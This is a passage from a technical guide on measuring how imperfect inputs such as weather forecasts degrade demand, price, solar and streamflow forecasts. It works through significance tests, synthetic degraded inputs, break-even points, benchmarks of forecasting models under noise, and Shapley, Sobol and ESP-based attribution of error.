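Fay and Ringwood used a different test for errors that move together. If two sets of errors both average zero and have equal variances, their sum and difference are uncorrelated, so a correlation between the sum and the difference means that one forecast is more accurate. They tested each hour of the day separately, and the weighted average beat the network using only past demand at the 5 percent level in 23 of the 24 hours. If there were no difference, about one of the 24 tests would reach that level by chance, so the result is strong, although the 23 successes are not independent because errors in neighbouring hours are related.

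Nested models are a problem mainly for comparisons with the no-input baseline. A model is nested in a larger one if it is the larger model with some coefficients set to zero. For example, a demand model without temperature is nested in one with temperature. If temperature were useless, the two models would make nearly identical forecasts given enough training data, so the differences d would shrink towards zero and the statistic would no longer follow the normal distribution. The larger model would also have a higher error because of noise from estimating coefficients that should be zero. The ordinary test therefore too rarely shows that an input helps. For squared errors, the Clark–West test corrects for this by subtracting the average squared difference between the two forecasts from the larger model's error before comparing.

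When one model is nested in another, the Diebold–Mariano test is biased against the larger model, so a significant result in the larger model's favour is still trustworthy. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) compares a blend of two conventional weather models with a blend that adds an AI weather model. The smaller blend is nested in the larger one because it is the same blend with a weight of zero on the AI model. The larger blend did significantly better on both squared error and CRPS. If the test had found no difference, the AI model might still have been useful.

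The operational and perfect-input runs usually avoid this difficulty, because they apply one fitted model to two sets of inputs, and the forecasts differ whenever the weather forecast was wrong. The test still applies only to those forecasts in that period, and cannot show whether the gap would be the same after refitting the model or with next year's weather forecasts.

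## Degrading the inputs on purpose

The operational run and the perfect-input run give a model's error at two levels of input quality. A company needs other levels to estimate the value of a slightly better weather forecast or the harm from a much worse one. An analyst can produce them by adding errors of a known size to the actual values and rerunning the model. Plotting the model's error against input quality gives a degradation curve. The method also helps when nobody kept the old forecasts, because the analyst can imitate them by degrading measurements.

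### Ways to worsen an input

The table covers eight ways of degrading the temperature input for the town whose evening demand is 100 + 2X + noise, where X is the temperature's departure from normal. The model keeps its slope of 2 MW per degree in every case. Its expected squared error is 16 with perfect temperatures, compared with 52 for the no-input baseline.

| Change to the input | Real fault it imitates | Example | Expected squared error (MW²) |
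|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random noise | An erratic sensor | Typical error of 1.5 °C, new every evening | 25 |
| Constant bias | A thermometer next to a warm wall | 1.5 °C too high every evening | 25 |
| Persistent errors | A weather forecast that stays too warm for days | Typical error of 1.5 °C, similar from one evening to the next | 25 |
| Time shift | A cold front that arrives a day late, or a wrongly set clock | Yesterday's temperature, which has a correlation of 0.8 with today's | 30.4 |
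| Missing values | A failed sensor or download | 10 percent of evenings missing and replaced by the average | 19.6 |
| Coarser resolution | A service that supplies only averages | The week's average, from which single evenings differ with a variance of 3 | 28 |
| Random reordering | None exactly; the values are realistic but fall on the wrong days | Temperatures shuffled among the evenings | 88 |
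| Archived older forecast | A missed update | A forecast that explains 70 percent of the variance instead of 80 | 26.8 |

Random noise, constant bias and persistent errors increase the forecast error by the same amount here because each has a mean squared error of 2.25, but they need different remedies. Lowering the model's constant by 3 MW removes the effect of the bias, while refitting the slope lowers the error under noise only to 23.2. Persistent errors do the most damage to totals. If the same formula holds all day, independent temperature errors of 1.5 °C in each of 24 hours typically make the forecast of the day's energy miss by 15 megawatt-hours. A temperature that is 1.5 °C too high all day makes it miss by 72 megawatt-hours.

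The pattern of missing values matters as well as their number. In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) deleted parts of the history that three general-purpose forecasting models read, using 12 datasets. Deleting three quarters of the values at scattered points raised the CRPS of their own model, t0-alpha, by 56 percent. Deleting the same number in unbroken blocks, as a sensor outage would, raised it by 42 percent. Scattered gaps also did more harm to the other two models, Chronos-2 and TiRex, a result that surprised the researchers. Their explanation is that such models read the history in chunks of consecutive values, and scattered gaps damage nearly every chunk, while a long gap leaves most chunks whole.

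Archived older forecasts are the most realistic way to degrade an input, because their errors are real. For example, an analyst can replace each day-ahead temperature forecast with the one issued a day earlier for the same hour. However, this provides only a few levels of quality, all worse than the current one. An archive may also mix several levels without labeling them. Brodeur, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Ensemble Forecasts*, point out that archived river forecasts reflect changes in skill over the years and forecasters' manual adjustments. Hindcasts, which rerun one fixed version of a forecasting system over past years, avoid both problems.

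### Imitating a forecast of a chosen quality

The simplest way to imitate a weather forecast is to add independent noise to the measured temperature. But the result varies more than the true temperature, whereas a good forecast varies less. If a weather service knows little about an evening two weeks away, it forecasts something close to normal, and it forecasts an extreme only when the evidence is strong. The town's original weather forecast has a variance of 7.2, while the true temperature has a variance of 9.

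A forecast's errors also fall on different days from those of a measurement with added noise. On evenings that turn out 5 °C warmer than normal, a forecast that explains 80 percent of the variance predicts 4 °C above normal on average. It is usually too low on the hottest evenings and too high on the coldest. A measurement with added noise is right on average even then, so a test that uses one misses errors that a power company would face at the worst times.

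To imitate a forecast that explains a share r of the variance of X, the analyst shrinks the truth and then adds a smaller amount of noise:

F = rX + e, where e is independent of X and has variance r(1 − r)Var(X)

Three short calculations confirm that F behaves like a good forecast:

Var(F) = r²Var(X) + r(1 − r)Var(X) = rVar(X)

Cov(F, X) = rVar(X)

Var(X − F) = (1 − r)²Var(X) + r(1 − r)Var(X) = (1 − r)Var(X)

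The forecast's variance equals its covariance with the truth, so regressing the truth on the forecast gives a slope of 1, and the forecast does not exaggerate. The squared correlation between the forecast and the truth is r, as intended. If X and e are normally distributed, the truth equals the forecast plus an independent unforeseen part, as in the town's original example.

For r = 0.8, the recipe gives 0.8X plus noise with variance 0.8 × 0.2 × 9 = 1.44. The forecast's variance is 5.76 + 1.44 = 7.2 and its error variance is 0.36 + 1.44 = 1.8, and both match the original forecast. The expected squared error of the demand forecast is 4 × 1.8 + 16 = 23.2, the same as in the operational run. On an evening 5 °C above normal, a noise draw of −0.7 °C gives a forecast of 3.3 °C, and the model predicts 106.6 MW instead of the 110 MW it would predict from the true temperature.

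The next table compares this recipe with adding noise to the truth. In each row, the two inputs explain the same share of the variance of X, and the demand model's slope stays at 2.

| Share of variance explained | Recipe: noise variance | Recipe: demand error (MW²) | Noise added to the truth: noise variance | Noise added to the truth: demand error (MW²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
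| 90% | 0.81 | 19.6 | 1 | 20 |
| 80% | 1.44 | 23.2 | 2.25 | 25 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 34 | 9 | 52 |
| 20% | 1.44 | 44.8 | 36 | 160 |

The two methods differ little when the inputs are accurate, but added noise makes the model look fragile when they are poor. With the recipe, the error rises in a straight line towards the baseline's 52 and never passes it, because a forecaster with no information predicts the average. With added noise, the error has no upper limit. An analyst who tests a model with added noise may therefore mistake a danger created by the test for a danger of using long-range weather forecasts.

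The recipe applies to departures from what is normal for the season and hour. Shrinking raw temperatures towards the yearly average would make July forecasts far too cool. The recipe also works poorly for rain and wind speed, because the noise can make them negative.

Noise that is independent from hour to hour can also degrade the input less than intended. Suppose the temperature stays 5 °C above normal for a whole day, and the analyst applies the recipe with r = 0.8 separately to each of the 24 hours. The errors mostly cancel in the day's average, so a model that averages the hours has an input that explains 99 percent of the variance instead of 80. The solution is to draw noise that persists as long as the temperature departures do. If the noise has the same correlations over time as X, neighbouring hours add no information and the share stays at 80 percent.

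River forecasters have worked on this problem for decades, because they need to test rules for operating reservoirs on years for which no forecasts exist. Lettenmaier's *Synthetic Streamflow Forecast Generation* (1984), an early example, generates forecasts of a chosen accuracy in which each error depends partly on the previous one. In *Generating Synthetic Streamflow Forecasts with Specified Precision* (2018), Lamontagne and Stedinger require artificial forecasts to have the right mean, variance and precision, and they criticise several published methods for producing unrealistic forecasts. Blending perfect inputs with average conditions is another way to reach an intermediate quality.

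Real forecast errors have more structure than any short formula. A presentation from CW3E, a research centre in San Diego that studies extreme weather and water, describes several features of this structure: the errors are correlated over time, across horizons and locations, and with the observations, and their distributions have odd shapes. One response is to draw errors from an archive instead of a formula. *A generalized approach to generate synthetic short-to-medium range hydro-meteorological forecasts* describes a model that learns the distribution of past errors, including how they vary together, and adds errors drawn from it to long records of observations.

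Brodeur and colleagues reuse whole forecasts. For a given day, their method searches the hindcasts of 1990 to 2019 for the 30 past days when the river's flow over the following days was most similar, and picks one at random. It then multiplies the set of forecasts issued on that past day by the ratio of the present flow to the past flow, separately for each day ahead. The method limits this scaling when the past flow was close to zero, because the ratio would otherwise make the forecasts unrealistically large.

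Brodeur and colleagues test artificial forecasts by running a simulated reservoir once with the real hindcasts and many times with artificial ones. A method for generating them passes if the real run looks like another random draw from the artificial runs. They introduced this test because standard forecast checks had missed weaknesses in an earlier method, which generated errors from fitted equations. At five California sites, the method that reuses whole forecasts consistently did better than the earlier one.

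### The break-even point

A model that keeps the slope it learned from accurate inputs can do worse with a bad input than with none. Suppose the model multiplies the input by β, and the supplied value misses the truth with a mean squared error of M. If these misses are unrelated to the other causes of demand, whose variance is σ², the expected squared errors are:

With the input: β²M + σ²

With the long-run average in its place: β²Var(X) + σ²

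The input makes the forecast worse when M exceeds Var(X), meaning that the supplied values are further from the truth, on average, than the long-run average is. This break-even point does not depend on how strongly the input affects the outcome or on how much other noise there is. For the town, it is a typical temperature error of 3 °C, and it would still be 3 °C if demand rose by 10 MW per degree. Bias counts towards M as much as random scatter does.

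Richard Ashley proved a theorem of this kind in 1983 for forecasters who feed predictions of the wider economy into their own models. *A Note on Forecasting with Econometric Models* (Allen, 1984) recommends using it to screen out inputs whose error exceeds their variance, but stresses that passing the test does not guarantee that an input helps. Ashley's own experiments left doubt about whether an input helped whenever the ratio of its error to its variance, M/Var(X), was above about 0.7.

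One reason is that other inputs may already contain some of the same information. Suppose yesterday's demand explains 40 percent of the variance of today's temperature departure. A baseline that uses yesterday's demand then has an expected squared error of 16 + 4 × 9 × 0.6 = 37.6 instead of 52. A model that uses the temperature forecast has to beat that lower figure, so the break-even ratio falls from 1 to 0.6.

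Allen's example is the cranberry harvest in Massachusetts from 1932 to 1979. The growers' cooperative, Ocean Spray, wanted a forecast of the yield to decide how many storage bins to lease. Allen's model used a time trend, two changes in farming methods and the temperatures of three months. Allen had to forecast the temperatures with a simple time-series model. A model without weather had a mean squared error of 57.32, and the table shows what happened when Allen added the temperature of a single month to it.

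| Month | Error of the temperature forecast (M) | Variance of the temperature | Ratio | Yield error with the actual temperature | Yield error with the forecast temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 13.87 | 14.81 | 0.94 | 57.27 | 57.32 |
| February | 15.71 | 17.19 | 0.91 | 49.87 | 60.52 |
| July | 3.20 | 2.98 | 1.07 | not tested alone | not tested alone |

July fails the screening test. February passes it, and knowing the month's actual temperature clearly helps, but using a forecast of that temperature makes the yield forecast worse than using no weather data. With only 48 harvests, chance probably affected the size of that loss. Allen advised using no weather data until the real measurements arrive.

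A reviewer suggested to Allen that the model could instead learn its coefficients from the forecast temperatures. Allen had not seen the idea described anywhere and expected it to give the same result as screening. Refitting in fact improves on screening, because it shrinks the slope, as in the previous section, instead of dropping the input. If the input is the truth plus independent noise with variance v, the refitted model's expected squared error is

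σ² + β² × Var(X) × v / (Var(X) + v)

This is always below σ² + β²Var(X), however large v is. The break-even point therefore applies only to a model that hasn't been refitted to its real inputs. With limited data, though, a nearly worthless input can still make forecasts slightly worse, even after refitting. Ashley returned to the problem in *On the Optimal Use of Suboptimal Forecasts of Explanatory Variables* (1985).

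The ratio is an estimate, so with a short record it can fall on the wrong side of 1 by chance. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) therefore turns Ashley's criterion into formal tests, one based on the ratio, one on the difference and one on Bayesian statistics.

### Noisy inputs on three electricity grids

*Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) is the most direct recent test of the break-even point in load forecasting. It uses five years of hourly demand data from each of three sources to forecast demand one day ahead.

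| Source | Years | Future inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO New England, a regional grid operator | 2015–2019 | Temperature, dew point and the operator's own day-ahead estimate of demand |
| An anonymous North American utility | 1987–1991 | Temperature |
| The California grid operator | 2021–2025 | Temperatures of five regions, and solar and wind generation |

Kaljevic and colleagues used about three and a half years of each series for training, six months for tuning and the last year for testing. Informer, TimesNet and Chronos-2 were the only three of the eight models that could use future inputs. Informer and TimesNet are neural networks that learn only from the dataset. Chronos-2 is the general-purpose model from the Munich study, and they tested it both as released and fine-tuned, meaning after some further training on the dataset.

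To set the amount of noise, they fitted a simple time-series model to each input's past and measured the standard deviation of the model's errors over the six months of tuning data. They then added independent, normally distributed noise to the input's future values at 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 times that standard deviation. They added the noise only at forecast time and left the histories clean, so no model could learn that its future inputs would be unreliable.

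The table gives the mean absolute error in megawatts. The history-only column shows the same model without any future inputs except the calendar.

| Data | Model | History only | Noise 0 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 464 | 230 | 267 | 337 | 986 |
| | Chronos-2, as released | 497 | 266 | 303 | 380 | 1,208 |
| | TimesNet | 567 | 264 | 273 | 301 | 707 |
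| | Informer | 616 | 318 | 350 | 431 | 1,230 |
| Anonymous utility | Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 63.2 | 45.3 | 50.4 | 59.3 | 130.5 |
| | Chronos-2, as released | 66.1 | 52.8 | 55.6 | 59.7 | 125.1 |
| | TimesNet | 72.5 | 51.3 | 53.1 | 56.8 | 122.5 |
| | Informer | 83.1 | 61.5 | 65.4 | 74.1 | 136.5 |
| California | Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 567 | 479 | 523 | 590 | 866 |
| | Chronos-2, as released | 604 | 550 | 618 | 733 | 1,267 |
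| | TimesNet | 698 | 549 | 555 | 572 | 846 |
| | Informer | 897 | 669 | 704 | 792 | 1,703 |

Perfect future inputs cut the error of the fine-tuned Chronos-2 by half in New England, by 28 percent at the utility and by 16 percent in California. It was the best model on all three datasets with no noise or with noise of half a standard deviation, but TimesNet beat it on all three at one standard deviation. By linear interpolation between the tested levels, TimesNet overtakes it at about 0.6 standard deviations in New England and 0.8 in the other two. A company that chose between them using only the perfect-input results would have picked the model that loses accuracy faster as noise increases.

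At noise level 5, every model on every dataset did worse than it did with no future inputs. In California, where perfect inputs help least, the break-even point comes at much lower noise. The fine-tuned Chronos-2 was already worse off at level 1, with an error of 590 against 567 without future inputs, and the released version was worse off at level 0.5. In New England and at the utility, both versions break even somewhere between levels 1 and 5, which are too far apart to locate the point well.

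TimesNet's own history-only error is a weak comparison, because a company without usable future inputs would switch to the best history-only model. In California, TimesNet's error at noise level 1 was 572, well below its history-only error of 698 but slightly above the 567 of the fine-tuned Chronos-2 with no future inputs, so the best choice at that level was to ignore the future inputs.

Kaljevic and colleagues say that real forecast errors can persist, be biased and depart from the normal distribution, and that they chose independent noise because it is easy to interpret. This choice probably affects the ranking of the models as well as the size of their errors. TimesNet picks out the strongest cycles in a series, and the researchers suggest that random disturbances blur these cycles less than they blur single values, though they did not test this. Smoothing removes independent hourly noise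 best. A forecast that is 2 °C too warm all day would be much harder to smooth away, so TimesNet's lead might shrink with realistic errors. In California, the noise was also independent between the five regions, so the average of the five temperatures has less than half the error of any one of them. A real heat wave that forecasters miss usually affects several regions at once.

The noise levels do not correspond to fixed levels of weather forecast quality. Level 1 is the error of a simple model that predicts each input from its own past, and a weather service's error may be much smaller or larger. A grid operator would have to compare its own forecast errors with the same standard deviation to know which noise level matches its forecasts.

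For New England, Kaljevic and colleagues added no noise to the operator's demand estimate, because it is itself a forecast of the target. Part of the fall from 464 to 230 therefore comes from using another forecaster's prediction, and the benchmark cannot show how much. Even with this clean estimate, the fine-tuned Chronos-2 had more than twice its history-only error when the temperatures were very noisy.

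### Retraining, time shifts and errors that grow

Errors grow much less when models are retrained on noisy inputs. Pütz, Glavas and colleagues (2026), in *SLiDE*, compared eight models that forecast the next day's electricity prices in five markets. They added noise to each future input, with a standard deviation half that of the input, and retrained every model on the noisy inputs. If the original input were perfect, the noisy version would explain 80 percent of the variance in the true values. The mean absolute error of their own model, SLiDE, rose by only 2 to 5 percent, depending on the market.

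The added noise probably has little effect partly because these inputs are already imperfect. They are the grid operators' day-ahead forecasts of demand and generation, not the values that later occurred. Prices also depend on much else, including their own recent past. On simulated data from a vibrating mechanical system, where a known outside force drives the motion and there is no other noise, the same treatment nearly tripled SLiDE's error, from 0.085 to 0.243 in standardized units. Another model, Koopman-Subnet, was more accurate than SLiDE with clean inputs, at 0.064, but slightly less accurate with noisy ones, at 0.250.

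Shifting inputs in time shows how closely a model relies on their timing. Meyer and colleagues forecast the German day-ahead price using forecasts of demand and of wind plus solar power, and shifted these two inputs by up to 64 hours in either direction. They scored the results by quantile loss, a measure for probability forecasts that is closely related to the CRPS. With correctly timed inputs, t0-alpha's loss was 51 percent lower than without them. Shifting the inputs by 16 hours roughly doubled the loss, removing nearly all of the benefit.

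When Meyer and colleagues put the hours of each input in random order, the forecasts were still better than with no inputs. In the town example, random reordering raises the error far above the baseline because the town's model keeps its slope. Meyer and colleagues' model, t0-alpha, infers the relationship from the history, which they had also reordered, so it could detect that the hourly values no longer matched the price. They think it still learned something from the general level of the inputs. As a control, reordering therefore distinguishes between what a model gains from an input's level and what it gains from its timing.

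Weather forecasts get less accurate further ahead, and a test can imitate that too. In *Can Time-Series Foundation Models Perform Building Energy Management Tasks?*, Mulayim, Quan and colleagues (2025) forecast the indoor temperature of several hundred homes over the next 64 hours from outdoor temperature, sunshine and the share of each hour the air conditioning would run. They added noise to the two weather inputs, with a variance proportional to the number of hours ahead. At a noise setting of 1, the typical error in these inputs is 1 unit after one hour and 8 after 64 hours. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the indoor temperature forecasts, in degrees Fahrenheit, over all 64 hours.

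| Model | No future inputs | Noise 0 | Noise 0.2 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (a linear model) | – | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.47 | 1.77 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | – | 1.42 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.64 |
| TimeGPT | 1.68 | 1.62 | 1.63 | 1.70 | 1.84 |
| Uni2TS | 1.59 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.59 |

The linear model was the best of the four up to a noise setting of 0.5. At 1 it was worse than Uni2TS, a general-purpose model that can forecast from past indoor temperatures alone. TimeGPT, another general-purpose model, passed its break-even point between 0.2 and 0.5. The noise hardly affected Uni2TS, but this is weak evidence of robustness because perfect inputs had improved its forecasts by only 0.01 degrees.

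Mulayim and colleagues kept the air-conditioning input perfect at every noise level, because in their setup a controller chooses it. They note that a real controller revises its plan every hour as forecasts change. Their curves therefore show how weather errors affect a fixed plan, and the effect on a working building would differ.

### Choosing levels and drawing the curve

The levels should include perfect inputs, the company's current input quality, any quality a supplier is offering, and enough lower levels to go past the break-even point, if there is one. For the town, these might be 100, 90, 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of the variance explained. The analyst should also give each level as a typical error in the input's own units, because buyers of weather forecasts think in degrees. For the town, 90 percent corresponds to 0.9 °C, 80 percent to 1.3 °C and 50 percent to 2.1 °C.

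For squared error, it works well to space the test levels evenly by share explained. If the target depends linearly on the input and the artificial forecasts follow the recipe, each 10 percentage points change the town's error by the same 3.6 MW². A bend in the measured curve then means that the model responds nonlinearly to the input or uses it badly. Kaljevic and colleagues jumped from 1 to 5 standard deviations, which multiplies the noise variance by 25. Adding levels of 1.5, 2 and 3 would have located most of the break-even points.

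Because the damage is random, the analyst should repeat it with new random draws and average the results. With one set of draws at the 80 percent level on 100 evenings, the town's gap of 7.2 MW² has a standard error of 2.4, as before. Averaging over 20 sets of draws on the same evenings reduces the standard error to 1.1. Even unlimited draws cannot reduce it below 1.0, because the remaining error comes from the limited sample of evenings and can be reduced only by adding more evenings.

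To make comparisons clearer, the analyst can reuse the same random numbers at every level of degradation and change only their size, so that chance differences between draws do not make the curve jagged. Every model should also receive inputs degraded in exactly the same way. Meyer and colleagues, for example, deleted the same values for all three models.

The graph plots forecast error against input quality, with a horizontal line marking the no-input baseline. It should have one curve for the model as it stands and another for the model refitted at each level of input quality.

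If the company has even a few months of real archived forecasts, the analyst should measure their quality and plot the real operational run as a single point. If the point lies well above the curve, the real errors probably differ from the artificial ones in some way, such as lasting for days or coinciding with the evenings of highest demand. The analyst should then change how the artificial errors are generated until the curve passes close to the point, and only then use the curve to estimate what a better forecast would be worth.

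## Dividing the gain among several inputs

Most models have several imperfect inputs, and a company that can afford to improve only one has to choose which. Suppose the town forecasts its demand on summer evenings from forecasts of temperature and relative humidity, because air conditioners work harder in hot, humid air. The analyst can run the model four times, with both forecasts, with only the temperature forecast replaced by actual values, with only the humidity forecast replaced, and with both replaced. The table gives the expected squared error of each run in MW².

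| | Forecast humidity | Actual humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast temperature | 30 | 26 |
| Actual temperature | 24 | 16 |

Correcting the temperature alone lowers the error by 6, and correcting the humidity alone lowers it by 4. Correcting both lowers it by 14, which is 4 more than the sum of the separate reductions.

The extra 4 appears because the errors in the two forecasts partly cancel. Relative humidity falls as air warms, so a weather service that forecasts an evening too warm tends to forecast it too dry. The temperature error pushes the demand forecast up while the humidity error pushes it down. Converted to megawatts, the temperature error has a variance of 10 and the humidity error a variance of 8, with a covariance of −2. All other causes of error add 16, so the operational error is 10 + 8 − 2 × 2 + 16 = 30. Correcting the temperature removes the 10 but also the cancellation,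 which had lowered the total by 4.

If the covariance were +2 instead, the operational error would be 38. The single gains would be 14 and 12, which add up to more than the joint gain of 22.

### Fixing one, spoiling one and averaging over orders

An analyst can divide the joint gain in at least three ways. The first is to fix one input at a time, starting from the operational run and replacing that input's forecast with its actual value. The second is to spoil one input at a time, starting from the perfect-input run and putting that input's forecast back. The third is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages an input's gain over every order in which the analyst could correct the inputs. Correcting the temperature first gains 6. Correcting it after the humidity gains 10, which is the joint gain of 26 minus the 16 from humidity alone. The temperature's Shapley value is the average,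 8.

| Method | Temperature | Humidity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing one | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Spoiling one | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Shapley value | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Only the Shapley values always add up to the joint gain, so they suit a report that must account for the whole input gap. The gains from fixing one input suit a company deciding which single forecast to improve this year, because the other forecast will stay as it is. The loss from spoiling one input estimates the harm to a company that has excellent data on both inputs and loses one of its sources.

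The methods disagree most when inputs duplicate each other. Suppose the town buys temperature forecasts from two services and refits its model for every run. If either service became perfect, the model would use only that one, and the input gap of 7.2 MW² from the original temperature example would close. Fixing one input at a time credits each service with 7.2, spoiling one at a time credits each with 0, and the Shapley value credits each with 3.6. An analyst who used only the spoiling method would conclude that neither service matters.

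Calculating the Shapley value requires a run for every combination of inputs. Three inputs take 8 runs and ten take 1,024, so an analyst with many inputs should either group them, for example into weather, prices and recent demand, or average over a random sample of the orders in which inputs can be made perfect. If the model needs refitting for each combination, even three inputs can take a lot of computing.

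### One weather variable at a time in a solar forecast

Sangrody, Sarailoo and colleagues (2017), in *Weather Forecasting Error in Solar Energy Forecasting*, corrected one weather input at a time in forecasts for the solar panels on a university roof in Binghamton, New York. Their small neural network predicted each day's peak output from sky cover, relative humidity and temperature. They trained it on measured weather, then ran it on archived forecasts from the US weather agency NOAA, made one to six days ahead, for the year starting in May 2016. The mean absolute error of the solar forecast was only 18 percent higher six days ahead than one day ahead.

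The next test replaced the forecasts of one variable at a time with measured values and left the other two as forecasts. Measured humidity reduced the percentage error the most, even though the sky cover forecasts were much less accurate. They were off by 24 to 36 percentage points on average, compared with 9 to 12 for humidity. Measured sky cover also helped, but less. Humidity had the strongest correlation with solar output, at −0.61, compared with −0.42 for sky cover. The value of correcting an input therefore depends on how strongly the model uses it as well as on how wrong it is.

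Humid air blocks much less sunlight than clouds do, so humidity probably helped mainly as a sign of cloud. The weather record also gave sky cover only in categories such as "partly cloudy", so Sangrody and colleagues sorted both the measurements and the forecasts into five levels. With finer cloud measurements, the order of the two variables might reverse.

The study includes five of the eight runs needed for a full comparison of three inputs: one with all forecasts, one with all measurements, and three that each correct a single variable. Without runs that correct two variables together, it cannot show whether measured humidity would still help a forecaster who already had measured sky cover. It also covers only one site and one year.

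### Sobol indices

Engineers use variance-based sensitivity analysis to find out which inputs cause most of the variation in a computer model's output. Its basic measure is the first-order Sobol index, which for an input A and a target Y is

S(A) = Var(E[Y | A]) / Var(Y)

By the law of total variance, the numerator is the amount by which learning A alone reduces an ideal forecaster's expected squared error. This gain therefore equals the index times the variance of the target. In the town where demand is 100 + 2X + noise, the temperature's index is 36/52 ≈ 0.69, and the gain is (36/52) × 52 = 36 MW².

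The total Sobol index corresponds to spoiling one input. It is the share of the variance that remains when the forecaster knows everything except A. *Global Activity Scores* (2025) also defines both measures for groups of inputs and calls them the lower and upper Sobol indices.

The two indices differ when inputs interact. Let R be the rainfall over a river basin and W the wetness of its soil, independent of each other and measured in standard deviations from normal. Suppose the river's flow differs from normal by R + W + RW. The RW term is there because wet soil lets more of a heavy rainfall run off into the river. The flow then has a variance of 3.

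| The forecaster knows | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3 |
| Rainfall only | 2 |
| Soil wetness only | 2 |
| Both | 0 |

Each input has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. The remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction, which a forecaster can predict only by knowing both inputs. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, so each input gets half of the variance. For independent inputs, the Shapley share always lies between the first-order and total indices.

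With p inputs there are 2^p − 1 indices, including one for every possible interaction. *Global sensitivity analysis of computer models with functional inputs* (2008) notes that this number quickly becomes unmanageable as p grows, so analysts use the total index, which is the sum of all the indices that involve a given input.

Sobol indices measure gains relative to a forecaster who knows only long-run averages, while a company starts from its current forecasts. To divide the input gap, the analyst has to apply the same formulas to the variance that remains after the operational forecast, which is 30 in the humidity example. An ideal forecaster who learned the actual temperature would also use it to correct the humidity forecast, because the errors in the two forecasts are related. If the errors are normally distributed, the gain is 6.4, for an index of 0.21, compared with a gain of 6 for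 the fixed model. Learning the actual humidity instead gives a gain of 4.5, compared with 4 for the fixed model.

*Sensitivity Measures Based on Scoring Functions* (Fissler and Pesenti, 2022) extends the idea from squared error to any consistent score. Its measure is the gain from using an input ideally, divided by the expected score of the best forecast without that input. The measure lies between 0 and 1, and under squared error it equals the Sobol index. The paper also defines the value of an interaction as the gain from using the inputs together minus the sum of their separate gains, or zero if the difference is negative.

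The gains from individual inputs can add up to more or less than the joint gain. If the target is the sum of two normally distributed inputs with equal variances and a correlation of ρ, each input alone explains (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance. With ρ = 0.5, each explains 75 percent, and the two shares add up to 150 percent. If the target is the product of two independent inputs with mean zero, neither input alone improves a forecast of the mean, but together they determine the target exactly.

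The ranking of the inputs can depend on the score and on which number the forecaster reports. In one published example, an insurer's loss comes from either small or large claims. Suppose small claims occur 90 percent of the time. Learning their exact size improves a forecast of the average loss, but it does not change the value at risk at the 99 percent level, because only large claims reach that level.

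### Known snow or known weather

For decades, river forecasters have divided the gain between two kinds of input. A river's flow over the next few months depends on the water already in the basin as snow and soil moisture, called the starting conditions, and on the weather to come. Better snow estimates require gauges and satellites, while better weather forecasts require climate models, so the division affects where the money should go.

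Ensemble streamflow prediction (ESP), which the US National Weather Service developed in the 1970s, treats the starting conditions as known and the future weather as unknown. A forecaster runs a hydrological model, which simulates how a basin stores and releases water, on observed weather up to the start of the forecast. The forecaster then runs the model forward many times, each time with the weather of a different past year, to produce an ensemble of possible flows.

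Wood and Lettenmaier (2008), in *An ensemble approach for attribution of hydrologic prediction uncertainty*, added the opposite experiment, reverse-ESP. It gives the model the actual weather of the forecast period but starts it from the snow and soil moisture on the same date in many different years. They scored both experiments against the model's own simulation with the actual starting conditions and weather, so the scores leave out the hydrological model's errors.

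Let h(s, m) be the flow that the model simulates from the starting conditions of year s with the weather of year m. The three errors are:

E(ESP) = average over all s and m of (h(s, m) − h(s, s))²

E(reverse-ESP) = average over all s and m of (h(s, m) − h(m, m))²

E(climatology) = average over all s and t of (h(t, t) − h(s, s))²

The climatology forecast uses the flows of other years, so it assumes no knowledge of the starting conditions or the weather. Wood and Lettenmaier divide each of the other two errors by the climatology error. A ratio near 0 means that the known input is enough for an almost perfect forecast, and a ratio near 1 means that knowing it does not help.

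A made-up river with three years of data shows the calculation. The flows are in arbitrary units.

| Starting conditions | Weather of year 1 (wet) | Weather of year 2 (dry) | Weather of year 3 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 (little snow) | **40** | 20 | 30 |
| Year 2 (average snow) | 70 | **50** | 60 |
| Year 3 (deep snow) | 100 | 80 | **90** |

The bold flows are those of the actual years. For ESP, comparing each flow with the bold one in its row gives an average squared error of 133. For reverse-ESP, comparing each flow with the bold one in its column gives 1,200. For climatology, comparing the bold flows with each other gives 933. Dividing by climatology's error gives ratios of 0.14 for ESP and 1.29 for reverse-ESP, so knowing only the snow removes most of the error, while knowing only the weather gives a larger error than climatology.

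The ratio is above 1 because the year with little snow happened to have wet weather. Reverse-ESP also pairs that wet weather with deep snow, which gives a flow of 100, higher than in any actual year. Wood and Lettenmaier likewise attribute ratios above 1 to combinations that spread the flows more widely than real years do.

When starting conditions and weather are independent, the ESP ratio is the total Sobol index of the weather, which ESP leaves unknown, and the reverse-ESP ratio is the total Sobol index of the starting conditions. The two ratios add up to 1 if the inputs do not interact and to more than 1 if they do.

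Wood and Lettenmaier applied the method to six-month forecasts for two basins from 1979 to 1999, starting in late January, April, July and October. The basin of Shasta Reservoir in northern California gets most of its rain and snow in winter. In late October its soil is dry and it has no snowpack, so the ESP ratio was close to 1 at every horizon and reverse-ESP was almost perfect. As snow and soil water built up over the winter, starting conditions became more important. During the change from the wet to the dry season, knowing them made forecasts useful for up to five months, until the autumn rains returned.

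The results were different in the upper Rio Grande in Colorado, which also gets summer rain. In late October, knowing the starting conditions greatly reduced the error for up to four months, because the river's small winter flow comes mostly from soil that the summer rain has wetted. From late January, the weather mattered more for February to April, since it determines when the snow melts. From late April, the starting conditions dominated again until the effect of the melt faded at the end of the summer.

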